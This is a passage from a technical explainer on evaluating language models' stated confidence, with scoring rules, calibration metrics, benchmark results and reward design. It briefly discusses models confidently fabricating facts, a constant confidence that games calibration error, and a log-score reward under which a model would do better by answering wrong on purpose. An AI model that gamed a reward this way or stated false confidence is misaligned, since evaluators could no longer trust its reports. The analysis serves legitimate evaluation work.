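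Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, often helped further. On science questions, ChatGPT's calibration error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Its confidence was hardly any better as a guide to which questions it would get right, so the extra guesses probably helped mainly by lowering its confidence overall. On the misconceptions, the error was higher, at 0.389 with one guess and 0.203 with four.

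Those models are long out of date. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They had each model answer 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset, and state its confidence in the same response. In a second call, they asked for the probability that this answer was true, and in three more calls they repeated the original question to measure agreement.

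The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and chance is 50%.

| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| Stated afterwards | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| Agreement with three more answers | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of agreement and confidence stated with the answer | 97.3% | 92.6% |

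DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the small differences in the table mean little. Asking DeepSeek for its confidence after it had answered did make it underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 77.6%, although 90.9% of its answers were right.

Agreement did much worse, though the test put it at a disadvantage. Three extra answers allow only four possible scores, and Meyer and colleagues matched answers against lists of accepted wordings instead of comparing their meanings. A better version of the method would probably score higher, but better matching wouldn't help when all three extra answers repeated the mistake, as they did in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

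The results also depended on careful marking. Meyer and colleagues read every answer that had been automatically marked wrong, reversed seven of those marks and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet. This kind of audit is worth doing because a correct answer wrongly marked as incorrect looks just like an overconfident error. However, they didn't audit the answers marked right, so their corrections could only make the models look more accurate.

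### How much the wording of the request matters

Meyer and colleagues kept 99 answers from each model fixed and asked for the confidence again in two ways. They paraphrased the original request, and separately they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%.

| Model | New request | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
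| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being wrong | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 5.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being wrong | 6.6 points | 6.1% |

If a hospital showed staff only answers with at least 80% confidence, a harmless change of wording would therefore change whether 4% to 9% of answers were shown. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, especially for Sonnet, whose randomness the researchers couldn't control. Giving each model the identical request twice would have measured that variation.

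Other studies are somewhat more reassuring. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two equivalent requests on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the two sets of values had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But correlation ignores shifts in the overall level, so it would have been 1 even if the second request had lowered every value by 20 points. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for an answer barely affected stated confidence (0.986 on its robustness measure), while rewording the request for confidence affected it more (0.913). Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

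The tone of a request also affects stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), approving remarks raised it the most, but critical and even irrelevant remarks raised it too. Requests for confidence should therefore contain no encouragement or criticism. It is also sensible to try at least two wordings on a sample and report the average change in confidence and the share of answers whose confidence crosses any threshold in use.

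### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models' confidence, including the percentage they state, affects their decision to answer. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA and recorded token probability and, in a separate call, stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Both measures of confidence from the first round helped predict which questions each model would decline.

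To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers added patterns associated with high or low confidence to the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention in that model. The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer only above a given level of confidence, but it didn't follow the threshold exactly. When its token-probability confidence was 80%, it still abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

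A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will give an answer than to whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". On the right-versus-wrong comparison used in the table of Meyer's results, stated confidence was on average 16 points better at predicting this decision than at predicting correctness.

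That gap alone is weak evidence, because if a model withheld every answer below some stated confidence, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly no matter how well it tracked the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision (a median of 64%, where chance is 50%) but not correctness (49%).

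This argument relies on token probability being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. It is less convincing for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, because they may have little uncertainty left when they write the final answer. In four of seven comparisons on those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. Most leading models now reason this way, so stated confidence may be the more useful measure for them.

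Across Kumaran's tests, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers 51% to 77% of the time, far below the 94% to 96% in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test. The studies used different models, and Kumaran's questions were mostly harder, with plausible wrong options. An evaluator shouldn't assume that stated confidence will work on other kinds of questions because it works well on trivia.

### Confidence in single claims

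Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Sonnet checked the 100 claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidence values. After corrections by hand, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted and 12 couldn't be decided. Average confidence was 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%. Five contradicted claims are too few for firm conclusions. The corrections may be more instructive, because Sonnet had originally marked 20 claims as contradicted and was wrong about 15 of them.

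Agreement can also provide a value for each claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Split the response into claims.
2. Generate several more responses to the same prompt, and score each claim by how strongly those responses support it.
3. If a single value for the whole response is needed, combine the scores, for example by averaging them.

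In the simplest version, another language model estimates the probability that each new response implies the claim, and the claim's score is the average. Suppose the original biography says "She studied law in Vienna". If two of five new biographies clearly say so and three don't mention her education, the score is about 0.4. The evaluator can instead average the probability that each response does not contradict the claim. The score is then close to 1, because none of the five biographies contradicts it. So a low score in the simplest version may mean only that most biographies leave out a minor detail.

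Bouchard and colleagues compared this with more complicated methods, such as turning each claim into a question and asking the model to answer it several times. The simple version did as well or better, and scoring claims usually worked better than scoring sentences. Removing low-scoring claims also made the responses more accurate. But a false claim that appears in every response will still score highly.

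### Reading confidence from the wording

Users rarely ask for a percentage, so hedges are often the only sign of confidence they get. Readers interpret the same hedge differently, and its meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent the confidence in a statement as a spread of values instead of giving each phrase a fixed probability. They use a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α / (α + β), is the confidence that readers perceive on average, and the sum α + β measures how much they agree.

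A single figure of 80% would hide how much readers differ. For example, α = 16 and β = 4 give a mean of 0.8, with most readers fairly close to it. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 the mean is the same, but many readers take the statement as practically certain and some as almost certainly false.

Yeh and colleagues used this approach to build a list of hedges with known spreads, then rewrote answers so that their wording matched a corrected level of confidence. The ratings of how confident each hedge sounded came from language models, not people, which is a weakness. An evaluator who wants to know what users will understand should have people rate at least a sample of the hedges. Comparing an answer's hedges with the model's stated confidence is also useful. If the model gives an unhedged answer but states 40% confidence when asked, a reader of the answer gets no warning that it may be wrong, even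 if the 40% is accurate.

### What goes wrong, and how to check

**Values bunch near the top.** Dai and Wang tested six models on a 0-to-100 scale, and the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. The problem can be worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. To check for bunching, an evaluator can count how often each value occurs before calculating anything else, then work out the accuracy at the most common value. Bunching is harmless if that accuracy matches the stated confidence. If it doesn't, a different scale may help, but raising the bottom of the scale doesn't, since replies on a 60-to-100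 scale clustered even more tightly near the top.

Models overuse round numbers when they state their confidence. Between 89% and 97% of the replies in Dai and Wang's test were multiples of five, although only 21 of the 101 possible values are. People round too, and rounding does little harm until the evaluator applies a threshold. If many answers have a confidence of exactly 80%, the result depends on whether the threshold is "above 80%" or "at least 80%". Model B avoided every penalty at the 90% threshold for this reason. Evaluators can check for this by calculating the result under both rules.

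**Some replies are unreadable.** A model may give no number, a range such as "80–90%", or "0.9" when asked for a percentage. Unusual scales make this worse. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of each model's replies were well outside that range, compared with none on the usual scale. The evaluator should save the raw replies, count the unreadable ones for each model, and compare the accuracy of those replies with that of the rest. If a model's unreadable replies are mostly wrong answers, dropping them will make its stated confidence look more accurate than it is. Replacing them with 50% is no better, because the model didn't give that number.

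**Asking for confidence may change the answer.** To check, the evaluator can run a sample of questions with and without the request. *Darmok* (2026) did this with 463 crossword clues, and accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points for both Gemini and Claude. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found no effect on accuracy across eight tasks. The risk therefore seems small, but *Darmok* counted only the clues that a model answered in time under both prompts, 311 of the 463 for Gemini. Removing the request for an explanation as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by about four points, so the two prompts should differ only in the request for confidence. The evaluator should also count how many individual answers changed, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

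**A model can abstain and still give a confidence.** "I don't know, 95%" could mean that the model is 95% sure it doesn't know, or that it filled in the number because the format required one. If software treats the reply as a wrong answer at 95% confidence, it scores a sensible abstention as a serious error. To catch this, evaluators can list every response marked "not attempted" that has a number attached, and exclude those numbers from any comparison with correctness. They can also instruct the model to leave the confidence blank when it abstains.

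If the evaluator needs a confidence for every question, it is better to ask for a best guess and a confidence before mentioning abstention, provided the question contains enough information to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that once they gave GPT-4o the option to abstain, its token probabilities already reflected the confidence threshold they had told it to use. Values collected at that stage therefore partly measure the decision to abstain.

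## Scoring confidence against correctness

An evaluator who has a mark and a stated confidence for every answer can check how well the two agree. In the running example, Models A and B each got six of ten questions right. Model A stated 80% confidence for five answers and 40% for the other five, while Model B stated 90% for all ten. Four standard measures all favour A, but they don't measure the same thing. In the formulas below, *q* is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

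### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *y*)² over all answers, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so B's six correct and four wrong answers average 0.330. The squared errors for A's five answers at 80% add up to 0.80, and those for its five at 40% add up to 1.20, for an average of 0.200. B would have scored better by stating 50% for every answer, which gives 0.25 whatever the model's accuracy.

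The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. The proof is short. Suppose a model believes that its answer has probability *p* of being right, and states *q*. It scores (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

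The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With a belief of 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 90% gives 0.33.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln *q* for a correct answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, averaged over all answers. It is also proper, and A again does better, with 0.587 against B's 0.984. The two scoring rules differ mainly in how they treat confident errors.

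| Confidence stated for a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite |

With the logarithmic score, one wrong answer stated with 100% confidence makes the average infinite. This matters in practice because some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Dai and Wang's test, often state exactly 100% and are sometimes wrong. An evaluator can cap confidence at 99%, but the choice of cap affects the result, because a cap of 99.9% would raise the score for each of those errors from 4.61 to 6.91. For this reason, the Brier score is usually the better default.

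### Calibration error and the area under the ROC curve

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k* and *N* is the total. Ten bins is a common choice, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten. A's calibration error is 0, because it got 80% of its 80%-confidence answers right and 40% of its 40%-confidence answers right. B's is 0.30, the gap between 90% and 60%. A root-mean-square version squares the gaps, averages them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more influence.

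The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each point on the curve plots the share of right answers at or above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers at or above it. For example, four of A's six right answers and one of its four wrong ones meet a threshold of 80%.

The area under this curve equals the result of the right-versus-wrong comparison from Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, with ties counted as half. Of A's 24 right-wrong pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 and ties in 10, so the area is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.708. All of B's pairs are ties, so its area is 0.5, the same as chance.

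| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.330 | Lower |
| Logarithmic score | 0.587 | 0.984 | Lower |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.30 | Lower |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.708 | 0.5 | Higher |

The area depends only on the order of the confidence values. If A had stated 99% instead of 80% and 98% instead of 40%, its area would still be 0.708, but its calibration error would be 0.385, worse than B's. The correct order is enough for a hospital that sends the least certain half of a model's answers to a doctor, but a patient who reads "98%" also needs that number to be accurate.

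### What makes up a Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and an evaluator can separate them again. If the answers are grouped by stated confidence, the score splits into

Brier score = calibration − resolution + base uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the model's confidence separates groups that differ widely in accuracy. Base uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy.

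| Model | Calibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

B's score is 0.13 worse than A's. Overconfidence accounts for 0.09 of this, and the other 0.04 is A's success in telling its better answers from its worse ones. Lowering every confidence to 60% would fix the overconfidence and bring B's score down to 0.24, but no such across-the-board correction could give it any resolution. (The split is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Bins that mix different values leave a small remainder.)

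Comparing Brier scores between models with different accuracy is risky because base uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy, differs between them. It is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time, and about 0.05 for a model that is right either 95% or 5% of the time. If the model that is right 5% of the time stated 5% confidence in every answer, its Brier score would be far better than A's, although hardly any of its answers would be usable. Brier scores should therefore always be reported with accuracy.

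Abstentions cause a similar problem, because all these measures cover only the questions that a model answered. If A withheld its five answers at 40% confidence, its Brier score would improve from 0.20 to 0.16, though its remaining answers would be unchanged. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can require an answer and a confidence for every question, or compare the models only on questions that both answered and report how many each declined.

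### How calibration error can mislead

A model can get a calibration error of 0 by stating its average accuracy every time. If B stated 60% for all ten answers, its calibration error would match A's, but a user couldn't tell from the confidences which answers to check. A developer could produce this result by measuring a model's accuracy on similar questions and replacing every confidence with that figure. A constant confidence leaves the area under the ROC curve at 0.5 and, in this example, the Brier score at 0.24, so reporting either alongside calibration error would reveal the problem.

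Binning can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a model states 81% confidence for 50 answers, all of which are right, and 89% for another 50, of which 35 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 80% to 90%. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the calibration error is 0. If the evaluator separates the two groups, each has a 19-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and the calibration error is 0.19. The model was also more confident in the group it answered less accurately.

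Narrower bins avoid this, but each contains fewer answers, and small samples push calibration error up. Chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and because the formula ignores their direction, gaps in different bins can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model that, like A, states 80% confidence for five answers and 40% for another five has only about a 14% chance of getting exactly four of the first group and two of the second right, which would give zero error. Its calibration error would average 0.15. With 500 answers at each level, the average would drop to about 0.016.

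A perfectly calibrated model can have a measured calibration error of 0.10 on a few dozen questions by chance. To estimate how much error chance produces, the evaluator can keep the model's stated confidences, simulate right and wrong answers at those rates a thousand times, and calculate the calibration error each time. Models being compared should also answer the same number of questions and have their answers sorted into the same bins, or the comparison will partly measure sample size.

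### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

One of the best-known results on calibration comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, a setup they took from SimpleQA. They reported root-mean-square calibration error. The last column below, calculated from the accuracy, estimates what the error would be if the model had always stated 100% confidence.

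| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

All five models were badly overconfident. GPT-4o was right less than 3% of the time, and its calibration error was as large as if it had stated about 92% confidence in every answer.

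Part of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 comes from getting more questions right, which leaves less room for overconfidence. But GPT-5's calibration error is also 25 points below what it would be if the model always stated complete certainty, compared with 8 points for GPT-4o, so its stated confidence seems to have improved too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as accurate as GPT-5, but its calibration error was much closer to the worst case. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 had nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy probably explains little of the 8-point difference between their calibration errors.

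These figures don't measure overconfidence in ordinary use, because the organizers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Selecting questions this way makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. If the benchmark keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model's stated confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 0%. The effect is strongest for the models used in the selection and should be weaker for later ones, which may find some of the questions easy.

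The results are also a poor guide to current models. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, came out in August 2025, and the error fell a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Certainty-based marking

Calibration error and the Brier score are hard to explain to exam takers. Certainty-based marking uses whole points instead, and students were using it long before anyone tested language models this way. It began as a joint project of several physiology departments in London, as Gardner-Medwin and Curtin recount in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, and later spread to other parts of the medical curriculum. Students choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer. The points below come from *Using certainty-based marking*, part of the documentation for the online course platform Moodle, and the expected points are calculated from them.

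| Level | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected points | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *p* | Below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4*p* − 2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9*p* − 6 | Above 80% |
| No reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never better than level 1 |

The changes at 67% and 80% come from comparing neighbouring levels. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds one point if the answer is right and subtracts two more if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only if the answer is more than twice as likely to be right as wrong. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds one point or subtracts four more, so the answer has to be more than four times as likely to be right as wrong. In general, if a higher level adds *g* points to a right answer and subtracts *l* more points from a wrong one, it is worth choosing when *p*, the probability of being right, is above *l*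 / (*g* + *l*).

Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, calls the scheme proper. This is true of the choice between levels, since students do best by picking the level that matches their belief, but students who are 81% sure and 99% sure both pick level 3. Moodle's documentation defines the levels by their marks, which avoids the ambiguity of phrases such as "very sure".

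To apply the scheme to the running example, the evaluator converts each stated percentage to a level. A's answers at 40% are at level 1 and earn two points. Its answers at 80% are on the boundary between levels 2 and 3 and earn six points at either level, so A's total is 8. All of B's answers are at level 3, where six right and four wrong give 18 − 24 = −6. If all of B's answers had been at level 1, B would have scored 6.

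A would also have scored 6 by choosing level 1 throughout, so it gained two points by choosing higher levels for its more reliable answers. *Confidence Based Marking*, an article on the scheme's use at University College London (UCL), says the scheme's main purpose is to reward this ability. Students benefit if they can tell when they have grounds for confidence or doubt, and gain nothing by being always confident or always unconfident.

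A wrong answer at level 1 still loses no points, so certainty-based marking gives no reason to abstain. Gardner-Medwin reported on its use in 17 medical exams at UCL, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions, where a blind guess at level 1 earns half a point on average. On open questions such as those in SimpleQA, a blind guess would earn almost nothing, but still more than "I don't know". An evaluator who wants models to abstain could deduct half a point for a wrong answer at level 1, so that answering would score better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 33% likely to be right. This would also lower the confidence above which level 2 is the better choice from 67% to 60%.

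### RadLE 2.0 and symmetric points

Medical tests of AI have also begun to score confidence. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), however, tested models on 50 difficult radiology images without asking about confidence. An exact diagnosis scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Radiologists averaged 83% and trainees 45%, while GPT-5, the best model, scored 30%.

RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis. Models can also answer "I don't know", which scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

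The maximum works out to 10 points per case. A model that stated full confidence on all 200 cases would need to get about 69% of them right to score 758 points, and about 75% to match the radiologists' score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to the radiologists', but didn't have the highest score. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often, especially open-weight models and those built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

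Equal gains and losses work well as a reason to abstain, but they can spoil the confidence scale. Suppose that every level of a scale is symmetric, with *w* points at stake. The expected score is then

*wp* − *w*(1 − *p*) = *w*(2*p* − 1)

If *p* is above one half, this is positive and grows with *w*, so the model should claim full confidence. If *p* is below one half, any answer with points at stake loses points on average, so the model should abstain. The middle confidence levels are never the best choice. A model that is 55% sure of a tumour should claim the same confidence as one that is 95% sure, and a doctor couldn't tell from their reports which model was more sure.

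Having equal gains and losses at the top level doesn't have to cause this problem. Here is an invented scheme for a scale from 0 to 4 that keeps them at level 4 but makes errors cheaper at the lower levels:

| Confidence level | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 12.5% |
| 1 | 4.4 | −0.6 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 2 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
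| 3 | 9.4 | −5.6 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| 4 | 10 | −10 | Above 87.5% |

Each level is now the best choice for some range of beliefs. Whether RadLE 2.0 encourages honest confidence therefore depends on the points at its lower levels. Anyone designing such a scale can check it by calculating *l* / (*g* + *l*) for each step up. If the result doesn't rise from one step to the next, at least one level is useless. A drawback of the invented scheme is that it rewards answers that are probably wrong if the model states low confidence, when a hospital might prefer "I don't know".

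### The Distributional Correctness Score

The measures so far use only the model's confidence in the answer it gave. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that it also matters where the rest of the probability goes. His score applies to multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option, and uses the probability that the model assigns to each option instead of a confidence it states. If *c* is the probability on the correct option, *w* the total on all the wrong ones and *k* the probability on "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness Score is

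DCS = (*c* − *w*)(1 − *k*)

The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one, and is 0 when the model abstains with certainty. The evaluator can also multiply *c* and *w* by separate weights to make errors count more. The ratio of the weights sets a confidence threshold, as an error penalty does.

In Burns's main example, two models both give the correct option a probability of 40%. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", for a score of (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", for a score of (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. Their accuracy is the same, because both give the correct option the highest probability. Burns considers the second more trustworthy because it puts most of its remaining probability on "I don't know" instead of on wrong options.

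Burns tested six small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters each, on 12 existing benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model's average score was negative. The best score on any benchmark was 0.19, which Llama 3.1 8B got on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Its accuracy there was 67.8%. Burns takes the results as a sign of widespread overconfidence.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the score also depends on how many options a question has. A model that has no information about the answer and spreads its probability evenly over *m* options, with none on "I don't know", scores 2/*m* − 1.

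| Benchmark | Usual number of options | Score for an even spread | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Winogrande | 2 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | −0.50 | −0.37 to −0.19 |
| GPQA | 4 | −0.50 | −0.45 to −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to 10 | −0.80 | −0.62 to −0.35 |

The models did worst on the benchmark with the most options and scored close to zero on those with two. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers isn't overconfident about any of them. It has only failed to assign that probability to "I don't know". Burns acknowledges that tasks with more options have a lower maximum score, so averages from different benchmarks shouldn't be compared directly.

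The score also isn't proper. Suppose a question has two options and a model estimates that one of them has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 when the favoured option is right and −0.2 when it is wrong, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports 100% and 0%, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, which is five times as high. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the same exaggeration would worsen the expected score from 0.24 to 0.40.

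Splitting probability between an answer and "I don't know" doesn't maximize the expected score either. If a model puts a share *s* of its probability on its favoured option and the rest on "I don't know", the expected score is *s*²(2*p* − 1). This is highest at *s* = 1 when *p* is above one half and at *s* = 0 when *p* is below it. A model trained to maximize the score would therefore put all its probability on either its favoured option or "I don't know", and would never produce the mixture of 40% and 39% favoured in Burns's example.

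Burns accepts that the score isn't proper and says this is intentional. He argues that factual questions have fixed answers, unlike tomorrow's weather, so it makes no sense to ask how often each option is correct. He wants the score to encourage trustworthy behaviour, particularly abstaining instead of being confidently wrong, rather than elicit calibrated probabilities.

The difference in aims is a fair defence, but the argument about fixed answers is weak. Calibration concerns how often a model is right across many questions, and this frequency exists even though each answer is already fixed. Damani and colleagues note that a model with limited information can be uncertain about a fully determined fact. The Distributional Correctness Score is best understood as an alternative to an error penalty for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether the answers a model gives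 with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time needs a proper scoring rule.

### Training a model on its Brier score

Damani and colleagues used the Brier score to train models as well as to test them. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing for the same reason that accuracy does. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence too, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

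reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*². (Multiplying these by 10 gives the points in the invented radiology scheme, with the five levels as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.)

Damani and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest expected reward by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance *p* of being correct. The expected Brier score is then *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*. Training therefore wouldn't favor giving answers known to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, because the Brier score would be perfect but the reward would be zero.

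Using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score can reward deliberately wrong answers. If a model is 50% sure of its answer, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The model does better on average by being wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being correct is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that other proper scores can replace the Brier score if they are bounded, which the logarithmic score is not.

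They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. These are the results on HotpotQA:

| Method | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
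| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same model, using token probabilities as confidence | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same model, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

For the model trained with the ordinary reward, the Brier score and calibration error both equal the error rate of 37%, and stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This is the pattern expected when a model states about 100% confidence in every answer. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong much better, with the highest area under the curve of all, but were almost as overconfident.

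The new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of the gain in the Brier score came from removing overconfidence. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence on every answer would score about 0.235, so the actual score of 0.21 implies that the model's stated confidence only modestly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Using a second model to estimate confidence came close to the same result, but training and running two large models takes more compute.

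The improvement carried over only partly to six other test sets, including SimpleQA. Average calibration error on these was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 after training with the new one. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the new reward (56.2%) than with the ordinary one (53.9%). In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

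A calibration error of 0.21 is still large, so a model that has learned to state well-calibrated confidence on one kind of question needs to be tested again on other kinds. The reward also doesn't encourage the model to abstain, because *p*² is never negative. It can train a model to state 5% confidence in a bad guess, but the developer still has to decide whether users should see that guess.

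## Telling calibrated error from confident fabrication

In the running example, model B described the launch of a service that never existed and stated 90% confidence. Even a calibrated model gets about one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence wrong, so the evaluator has to check B's other answers at that level. If about one in ten of them are wrong, the invented launch is a calibrated error, however bad it looks, but if clearly more are wrong, it is a confident fabrication.

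### Comparing errors with the number expected

To get the expected number of errors, the evaluator adds up the stated chance of being wrong over all the answers. Model A should make one error in its five answers at 80% confidence and three in its five at 40%, and it made exactly that many. Model B should make one error in ten at 90% and made four. If B's stated confidence were right and its answers were independent, the chance of exactly *k* errors would be

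C(10, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

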